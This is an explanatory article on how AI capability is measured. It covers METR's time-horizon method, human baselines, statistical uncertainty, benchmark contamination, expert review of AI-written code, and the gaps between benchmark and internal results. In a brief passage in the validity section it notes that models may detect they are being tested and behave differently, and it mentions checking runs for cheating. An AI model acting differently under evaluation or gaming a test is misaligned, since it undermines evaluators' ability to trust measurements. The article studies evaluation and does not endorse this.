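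Leading models are often only a few points apart on coding leaderboards, and differences in hardware alone can change scores by more than that. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until they know the set-ups match. It also recommends that benchmarks specify the resources guaranteed to each task and the higher limit at which a run is killed. Anthropic says these two levels should be set so that the scores they produce agree within the noise.

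### What successes and failures show

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, for instance by improving the harness, raising the budget or allowing more attempts. A success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a test network once, it can do so under those conditions, provided the grader is right and the model didn't look up the solution. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have stopped too soon or given it poor tools. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could complete the whole attack.

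More failures under the same conditions do little to distinguish between these explanations, but how the runs fail can help. Among the failed Terminal-Bench runs in which models received feedback, 39% had run out of tokens, so a larger budget might have let some of them succeed. On SWE-Bench Pro the figure was about 1%, and nearly all the other failed runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. More tokens alone would probably not have helped those runs, though a different harness might have.

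A model's failure is more convincing evidence of its limits if it also fails with a different approach. METR's February 2026 tests compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5. Neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon, so METR's usual results for those two models were probably not far too low. But evaluators can never try every harness. McFadyen and colleagues used only simple methods, so they describe their scores as a conservative lower bound.

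### What a report has to disclose

Many published scores lack the information needed to compare them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit and 34 did not state the number of runs per task. For two scores to be comparable, both reports need to state:

- the exact model version, its reasoning setting, and the provider and interface
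- the harness and its version, the prompt, the tools and any internet access
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and money per run, and which tokens count
- the number of runs and submissions, any feedback between submissions, and the rule for combining results
- the guaranteed and maximum computing resources, and the treatment of technical errors
- the tasks and the grader

Liu and Han add that anyone who claims a gain from a new harness should publish a rerun of the old one alongside it.

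If one developer discloses that it allowed 1 million tokens per task and another that it allowed 10 million, readers can tell that the comparison is unfair but not which model would score higher at equal budgets. The second developer could publish a curve of its model's score against tokens used, which would show roughly how the model had done by 1 million tokens. This requires no new runs, only a record of how many tokens each successful run took to succeed.

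## Human baselines and the uncertainty of time horizons

A time horizon has more sources of error than a score because it depends on how long people take to complete tasks as well as on which tasks the AI system passes. Even with the token budget and harness fixed, the evaluator has to decide which people to time, what to do when they fail, and how to turn the results into one number. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its chart of horizons against release dates became one of the best-known depictions of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders have been able to examine the chart's errors in unusual detail.

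### From task results to a horizon

The suite behind METR's estimates for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Of the 228, 66 are very short software actions, 157 come from HCAST (a collection covering software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning), and 5 are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. Each task has a human time, which METR either measures or estimates. An agent typically attempts each task eight times, and every run counts as a pass or a fail. (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives six runs per task.)

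METR then fits a curve for each model:

chance of passing a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since a task with t = h has a chance of 1/2, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time taking the place of difficulty. METR chooses the h and β that maximise

sum over tasks of w × [S log P + (1 − S) log(1 − P)],

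where P is the chance that the curve predicts, S is the share of runs the model passed, and w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Rearranging the curve gives the horizon for any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the fitted curve. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Both horizons are calculated from h and β, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR notes that a model can lower its 80% horizon by doing better on the tasks it usually fails, because the fitted curve becomes shallower.

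METR calculates a confidence interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the runs on each task. It refits the curve to this sample, repeats the procedure many times, and reports the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval reflects chance variation in the choice of tasks and between runs, but does not account for error in the human times or the assumed shape of the curve.

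A model can consistently pass some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More generally, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, while the kind of curve METR uses predicts about 60%. Extra runs on the same task therefore add much less information than one would expect from the number of runs.

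The curve also can't show why success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent failed at the same constant rate per hour of human work on every task, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's was only about 10%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that such a shallow curve could arise because each task has its own constant failure rate, or because failure rates rise or fall during a task. METR's data include each task at only one length, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. A horizon is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do if the same task were twice as long.

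### How METR times people

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time.

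About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people succeed, one in 2 hours and the other in 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would raise the human times by about 25%.

METR's decision to leave out failed attempts is more debatable. It left them out because people often failed for reasons irrelevant to the task. Still, if someone works for ten hours without finishing, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than ten hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

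The choice of people, by contrast, makes the horizons longer. METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, which would shorten the human times and therefore the horizons. People who already knew the project would have the same effect. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

METR has no usable human baseline for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. These gaps are concentrated among the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring current models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times. RE-Bench gives people a fixed eight hours, so its human times partly reflect that limit.

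In March 2026, METR estimated how noisy these times are by comparing several people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with the times people later recorded. About 80% of single baselines were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4, so a task estimated at 16 hours could plausibly take 4 hours or 64. METR had to use the average baseline as a stand-in for the true length. If the errors are independent, averaging four baselines narrows the factor of 3 to about 1.6.

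### How far each source of error moves the estimate

The same METR analysis measured how much recent models' 50% horizons depend on choices that another careful team might have made differently.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Covered by the published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | No |
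| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Partly |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0 to 60% possible | No |

The curve's shape matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success and the run fails, the log-likelihood falls by 6.9, ten times as much as it would if the predicted chance were 50%. Avoiding such large drops makes the whole fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

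METR showed how strong this effect is by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. METR also tried alternatives, and the one that best predicted results on unseen task families gave every model the same slope. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours.

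Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also made the curves too shallow because it mistakenly penalized steep slopes. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

About 15% of the tasks are publicly available, so a developer could have trained on them. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that difference of nearly five hours comes from the five problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0 and 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 passed between 86 and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the results legitimate because Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

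Noise in the human times widens the uncertainty and also biases the horizons of the strongest models upwards. Suppose two tasks actually take 10 hours each, but METR records one as 5 hours and the other as 20. A model that passes both appears to have passed a 20-hour task. In the middle of the suite, longer tasks whose recorded times are too short roughly balance this error. At the top, the longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates, and the suite has no tasks of greater length to balance them.

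METR tried to correct for the bias by adding more noise to the human times, recording how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes increased it by 150%. As a simpler check, METR capped all human times at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

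Using only private tasks and correcting for noise gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure and at the bottom of its published interval. This may not be the best estimate, because these choices mostly lower the horizon, while counting failed baselines would raise it. The sizes of these opposite biases are uncertain, and there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel.

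### Why the intervals widened

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs longer tasks that the model mostly fails as well as shorter ones that it mostly passes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks driving its original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in the first suite took 8 hours or more. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Many successes on short tasks ruled out a very low horizon, but the upper limit was high because there were few failures on long tasks.

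This shortage makes the bootstrap interval wide. When METR draws 80 families with replacement, a given family is missing from about 37% of the draws. If three families account for most of a model's failures on long tasks, all three are missing from about 5% of the draws. In those draws, the fitted curve may not fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. The upper limit is the value that 2.5% of draws exceed, so these draws are enough to determine it.

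Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. Opus 4.5's estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. The uncertainty grew again about three weeks later, when METR added Opus 4.6 in February. That model's interval after the March correction was 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

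Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because all the models attempt the same tasks. But METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### What longer tasks would cost

Longer tasks with measured human times would narrow the intervals, but they are expensive. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two successful baselines per task. That takes 50 × 2 × 32, or 3,200 hours of expert work, even if nobody fails. At $75 to $250 an hour including bonuses, the pay would be $240,000 to $800,000. If half of the attempts fail, and failed attempts take about as long as successful ones, the pay doubles. Writing the tasks would add $750,000 at $15,000 each, the figure Heiner assumed for a programming benchmark, so the total would probably exceed $1 million.

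The precision this buys is still modest. With n tasks near a model's horizon, the standard error of the logarithm of the horizon is roughly

1 / (β × √(n × 0.25)),

if the tasks are independent and β is known. For 50 tasks and Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6, that is 0.47, so the new tasks alone would determine the horizon to within a factor of about 2.5 either way. The existing tasks would narrow this somewhat. Reaching a factor of 1.6 from new tasks alone would take 200 of them.

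METR could save money by having experts estimate the human times instead of timing people. A slope of 0.6 implies that tasks of equal human length differ in difficulty for an AI, with a typical spread equivalent to a factor of about 20 in human time. An expert's estimate is typically off by a factor of about 3. On the logarithmic scale, these errors account for only about an eighth of the total variance, so spending money on extra tasks reduces random error more than spending it on extra baselines. But if experts consistently overestimate long tasks, more estimates will repeat the same error, and only timing people can reveal it.

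Time is as much of an obstacle as money. Ten people working full time would need two months to complete the 3,200 hours. Writing the tasks and finding people who can do them would take additional time. Testing an AI model is much quicker. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs for a model could finish in about a day, though repairing broken tasks and checking runs for cheating usually takes one to two weeks.

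If horizons double every four months and the best model's horizon is 16 hours when the work begins, it will reach 64 hours eight months later. The 32-hour tasks would still provide some information, but the model's 50% horizon would be longer than any of them, so its estimate would depend on the assumed curve. METR's original researchers wrote and baselined only as many tasks as they needed for a robust result, because both steps were so expensive.

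### The November 2026 update

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, extended the measurements to longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The update also includes tasks that require judgement, on which the models did much worse.

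The result fits METR's earlier figures. Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 40 hours by about August. The agreement is reassuring about the broad pace, but it depends heavily on the estimated times. If the experts overestimated the new long tasks by a factor of 2 and the older human times were right, the 40-hour result would really be 20 hours, and the rise from 12 hours would imply a doubling time of more than eight months over that period.

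The same error changes the estimated doubling time much less over a longer period. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 6.7 times in two years. Removing one of those doublings lengthens the doubling time only to 4.2 months.

### What critics and defenders dispute

The pseudonymous writer shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that METR's results for that year rested on the 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where the leading models' horizons then lay. METR fits its curve to every task, however. With a slope of 0.6, a task a tenth as long as the horizon provides 64% as much information about the horizon as a task of exactly that length.

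But this defence holds only if the logistic curve is right, and later results support the concern about individual models. The January revision of the suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and o3's by 29%, and lowered the horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57%. The new estimates generally stayed within the old intervals, so the intervals had represented the uncertainty fairly well, but readers who quoted only the central estimates would have missed it.

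Jonas Moss (2026) raised a different objection, that METR's data can't distinguish between growth trajectories, such as exponential growth, where the doubling time stays constant, and superexponential growth, where it keeps shrinking. For example, one model might have horizons doubling every six months for two years, while another has a steadily rising growth rate, so the doubling time shrinks from 8 months to 4.8. Both models produce four doublings in the two years, and their horizons never differ by more than about 16%, far less than the error in any single horizon estimate. Over the following two years, the first predicts a 16-fold increase and the second a 64-fold increase.

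METR's reply covers only part of this. METR found that an exponential trend fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a specific date. This rules out some extreme shapes but not a mild acceleration. METR acknowledges that there is little evidence on how superexponential future growth will be, although some forecasts depend heavily on it. In the AI Futures timelines model, changing that assumption can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

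Nguyen and Fithian criticised the curve itself in October 2026, when they found the nearly flat stretch of difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. They replaced METR's straight line for difficulty against the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f that all 26 systems share:

log odds of success = ability − β × f(log t).

The flexible curve predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, so the evidence comes from pooling the systems. Estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincided.

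Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis does not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart. When they plotted the systems' estimated abilities instead of their horizons and rescaled the axis, the result matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where the conversion into human minutes is poor. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between ability and human minutes could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in the suite. METR's new week-long tasks are in that range.

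### Why the trend is more certain than its points

ErnestScribbler's check in November 2026 found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These findings are compatible because the chart has a logarithmic scale. If horizons double every D months, then after T months

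log₂(horizon) = a + T/D.

Multiplying every human time by a constant c adds log₂(c) to the right-hand side and leaves the doubling time D unchanged. If all of METR's baseliners took twice as long as the people a reader has in mind, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be correct.

Random errors matter less for the trend too, because the horizons span a wide range. Suppose an evaluator measures 12 models, released six months apart, whose horizons double every 6.5 months. Each horizon has a 95% interval of a factor of 2 either way, which is a standard error of about 0.51 doublings. Dividing 0.51 by the square root of the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average gives the standard error of the growth rate, 0.007 doublings a month. The 95% interval for the doubling time is then about 6.0 to 7.1 months.

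METR's real interval for 2019 to 2025 is somewhat wider, at 162 to 223 days, but proportionally far narrower than the interval for any one model. With only five models released over one year and a true doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives an interval of 2.6 to 5.8 months. The recent pace is therefore much less certain than the long-run pace, as METR's comparison of its two suites shows.

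| Models included | Doubling time, original suite (days) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 197 |
| From 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top row matches closely partly because METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, revising the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the revised tasks and to noise between runs, and relatively little to new evaluation software. ErnestScribbler's limit of 10% applies to different treatments of the human times, so it does not cover the larger effect of revising the tasks. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals for individual horizons by only 14%.

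An error that grows with task length can also bias the trend. METR's human times span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the overestimate grows gradually from nothing for the shortest tasks to a factor of 2 for the longest, one of those doublings is spurious, and the true doubling time is about 8% longer than the measured one. If only the longest tasks have the error, it affects the most recent models almost exclusively and can look like an acceleration. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility for 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no baselines. ErnestScribbler identified a related bias that can't be tested with the public data. If METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

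For long-range forecasts, an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in any model's horizon. Going from a 40-hour horizon to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 5.6 doublings. That is 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 36 months at the long-run rate of 196 days per doubling. Misjudging the starting horizon by a factor of 2.3 shifts the faster forecast by only about four months.

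## When a precise score does not measure the capability of interest

Extrapolating a time horizon to a working year assumes that success on METR's tasks is evidence of how a model would perform over a year in a job. More baselines and longer tasks would make the horizon more precise without testing that assumption. METR's suite mostly covers software and research. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon on software tasks corresponds to 7 to 18 minutes on visual computer tasks.

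### From a score to a claim

The test theorist Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), treats validity as an argument that leads from a score to a claim in several steps, each of which can fail. For the software repair benchmark, the evaluator must assume that the grading is correct, that results on these tasks hold for similar ones, and that success on such tasks correlates with success in maintaining a real program. Anyone who replaces a programmer with the model also assumes that this much success is enough for the job.

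A confidence interval accounts only for the uncertainty in generalizing from the tested tasks to similar ones. Suppose a model passes 80% of 2,000 program-repair tasks, which gives an interval of ±1.8 points, but the programs' maintainers would accept only half of the passing repairs. The model then produces an acceptable repair on 40% of the tasks, which is far outside the interval.

A little expert review would help much more here than a larger benchmark. If maintainers reviewed 100 of the passing repairs and accepted 50, the estimate would be 40% ± 8 points. That interval is more than four times as wide as the original, but it estimates the quantity of interest. At an assumed $50 each, the reviews would cost $5,000.

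### A review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark papers often don't justify these assumptions. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 experts answered the same questions about each paper, including what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from and how its authors justified their claims.

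About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, meaning that researchers don't agree on what a term such as "reasoning" covers. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, such as reusing questions from existing exams because they were at hand. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models.

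These counts are based on what papers report, so a benchmark may be better than its paper suggests. They also cover only academic publications, not the private tests that AI companies use. Still, if a paper doesn't explain why its benchmark measures the intended capability, readers can't check that reasoning.

The review makes eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the ability, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, and sample tasks that represent the ability as a whole. They should state the limits of any reused data, plan for leaks, compare models statistically, and analyse the models' errors. They should also explain why the score supports the claim. Most of this takes thought more than money, but representative sampling can be expensive because the tasks that are easy to find or grade rarely represent the whole ability.

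### Tasks that a program can grade

A program can grade a task only if someone can define success in advance. Automatic grading therefore favours self-contained tasks with clear goals, whereas real work often depends on knowing a project's history and deciding what would count as a good result.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's time-horizon paper, compared its test tasks with real work using 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. METR's longer tasks averaged about 3 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, even after METR controlled for task length.

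Any task that a program can grade can also be used to train a model, because reinforcement learning works by rewarding successful attempts. A test author who wants tasks that a program can grade, but that don't overstate real-world performance, therefore has to make them more realistic than the AI companies' own training environments. METR considers this hard. Training on such tasks is legitimate and does make models better at them, but the score may rise faster than the wider ability it is supposed to represent.

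Evaluators can estimate this gap by asking experts to judge work that has passed the automatic grader. This takes expert time for every piece of work, and evaluators have to repeat it for every new model.

Models may also detect that they are being tested, or search for how the test is scored, and behave differently than in ordinary use. To estimate the effect, people have to read records of ordinary use, which usually only the developer has, and compare them with the test results.

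### Leaked test content

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. The most direct way to measure it is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and see whether scores fall. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), with 1,205 new problems modelled on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K's problems also tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation.

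A drop could also mean that the new problems are harder. Testing models whose training ended before the original benchmark came out helps separate the two explanations, since those models should do equally well on both sets if the sets are equally hard.

If a model scores about 80% on a benchmark of 500 tasks, testing it on 500 new tasks can reliably detect a drop of about 7 points. Writing the new tasks would cost $10,000 at $20 each, a plausible price for school mathematics. At $500 each, the lower prize for questions in Humanity's Last Exam, they would cost $250,000. Even unlimited new tasks could not reliably detect a drop of less than 5 points, because the score on the original 500 has its own sampling error.

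Evaluators can save money by using tasks with known release dates. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ended. The contests pay for writing the problems, but this approach works only for abilities that somebody regularly writes new tests for.

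### Code that passes tests but not review

Scores on the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified can overstate how well AI agents do real work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 repairs written by AI agents, as if deciding whether to add them to the project. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automated tests. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and violations of the projects' conventions.

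Maintainers are imperfect graders too. METR mixed in 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. With only 47 human repairs, the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, which alone would put the corrected rate anywhere between 42% and 62%.

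The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after comments from the maintainer. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The result is good evidence that a SWE-bench score does not measure the share of repairs a project could use without further work.

### METR's judgment tasks

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgment tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

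The models are improving at designing evaluations, however. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating and the finding that no design was useful can both be true only if the bar is lower than usefulness to METR's own staff, so the two should not be read as points on the same scale.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. On a separate, open-ended research task, the model had to choose which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, and it chose poorly. This weakness bears directly on research, but one task is not enough to establish how common it is.

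In September, METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release on five tasks, including LMCA, a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. Such a test is cheap to repeat because the ratings are collected in advance and a program can compare a model's scores with them. But the test measures agreement with those raters, and competent people disagree about philosophical arguments.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

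Companies that build AI can also examine how their models do on tasks their own employees give them. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The follow-up also looks at where the performance of OpenAI's agents remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help.

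The two announcements describe different capabilities, so they do not contradict each other. An agent may finish a three-day task with a researcher's guidance and still fail more than half of three-hour tasks on its own.

The 46% is also an average across kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. This average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If 70% of the tasks were training-run checks and 30% were inference coding, agents would succeed at 63%. With the proportions reversed, equally capable agents would succeed at 41%. People tend to delegate harder work as agents improve, so the success rate on delegated tasks can understate progress.

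Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end. It adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

### Are the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps like for like?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the companies' data to make a broader criticism. Naam compares models' horizons, the lengths of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. For matching models, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam puts the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

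The direction of the gap is well supported. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI itself says its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the two quantities in the ratio differ in several ways.

Naam infers the longer horizons, which METR did not measure, from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the past relationship between the index and METR's results. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and found an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. If that had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached a little over 4 hours by September. The inferred 26.7 hours is about six times as long. Some newer models may have been above the trend, but a good part of the 133-fold gap could come from the inference rather than from a difference between benchmarks and real work.

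Impossible tasks are another problem, and one that Naam's critics have raised. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, while an employee may ask an agent for something that cannot work or that needs information the agent doesn't have. This matters a great deal at 80% success. Take a logistic curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% in the middle of the two-to-four-hour range, roughly what OpenAI's figures imply. If 10% of the tasks at every length were impossible, the 80% horizon on the others would be about 30 minutes, and if 15% were impossible it would be about 50. If 20% were, no agent could reach 80% at any length. (METR gives the same warning about its own suite at higher success rates, where 2% of faulty tasks would make every model's 99% horizon zero.)

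The human times may also refer to different people. METR's horizons are based on the time taken by skilled professionals who are new to the project. In a small experiment in METR's original paper, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code, and the agents' success fitted the contractors' times better. If OpenAI and Google count the time their own researchers would need, they would record a much shorter time for the same task than METR would.

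Multiplying a factor of 2.5 for impossible tasks by a factor of 5 to 18 for familiarity gives a range of about 12 to 45, enough to account for Naam's ratios of 33 and 41. Nobody has shown that both corrections apply in full, so they may not explain the whole gap. But because they could, the ratios can't be taken as a measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate ability.

Ratios of human time can also exaggerate differences in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If the same is true of the companies' tasks, going from 12 to 30 minutes multiplies Naam's ratio by 2.5 but reflects almost no difference in what the models can do. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that show how human time relates to difficulty for AI.

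For some claims, the companies' figures are still the right ones. OpenAI's figure of 46% on employees' tasks is a better measure of how much of its research its agents can do unaided than any time horizon from a benchmark. Even the benchmark may understate what agents can do with a clear specification. Cotra points out that agents have written browsers and C compilers, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would suggest.

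### Realism, cost and repeatability

METR describes benchmark design as a trade-off between realism, diversity, the fixed cost of building tasks and the variable cost of running them. Realistic tests also tend to be harder for others to repeat.

| Source of evidence | Cost of each result | Can outsiders repeat it? | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that a program grades | Model fees | Yes, if the tasks are public | Clear goals and little context |
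| Expert review of a model's work | Model fees and expert time | Partly, since other experts may disagree | Reviewers' own standards |
| Records of employees' tasks | Little beyond the work itself | No | A changing mix of tasks |

Judgment tasks are expensive because even a clear result needs many reviews. If METR's staff rejected all 20 of a model's evaluation designs, the model might still produce a useful one up to 14% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 rejections in a row. At an assumed two hours per design and $100 an hour, that costs $11,800 for each model. The staff's standards may also shift between models, for instance because they have seen many similar designs.

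Companies get their internal data almost for free because they would pay for the work anyway. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. But outsiders cannot rerun the tasks, and they see only what each company chooses to release. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it has published less detail than OpenAI.

### Tracking change with a biased test

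A common reply is that a benchmark can exaggerate ability and still measure progress correctly. Let k be the ratio of a model's horizon on a benchmark to its horizon on real work. If k stays constant, both horizons double at the same pace, just as a constant error in the human times leaves the doubling time unchanged. A benchmark that always exaggerates the horizon 30-fold would still measure the trend correctly, though it would be useless for deciding what to delegate.

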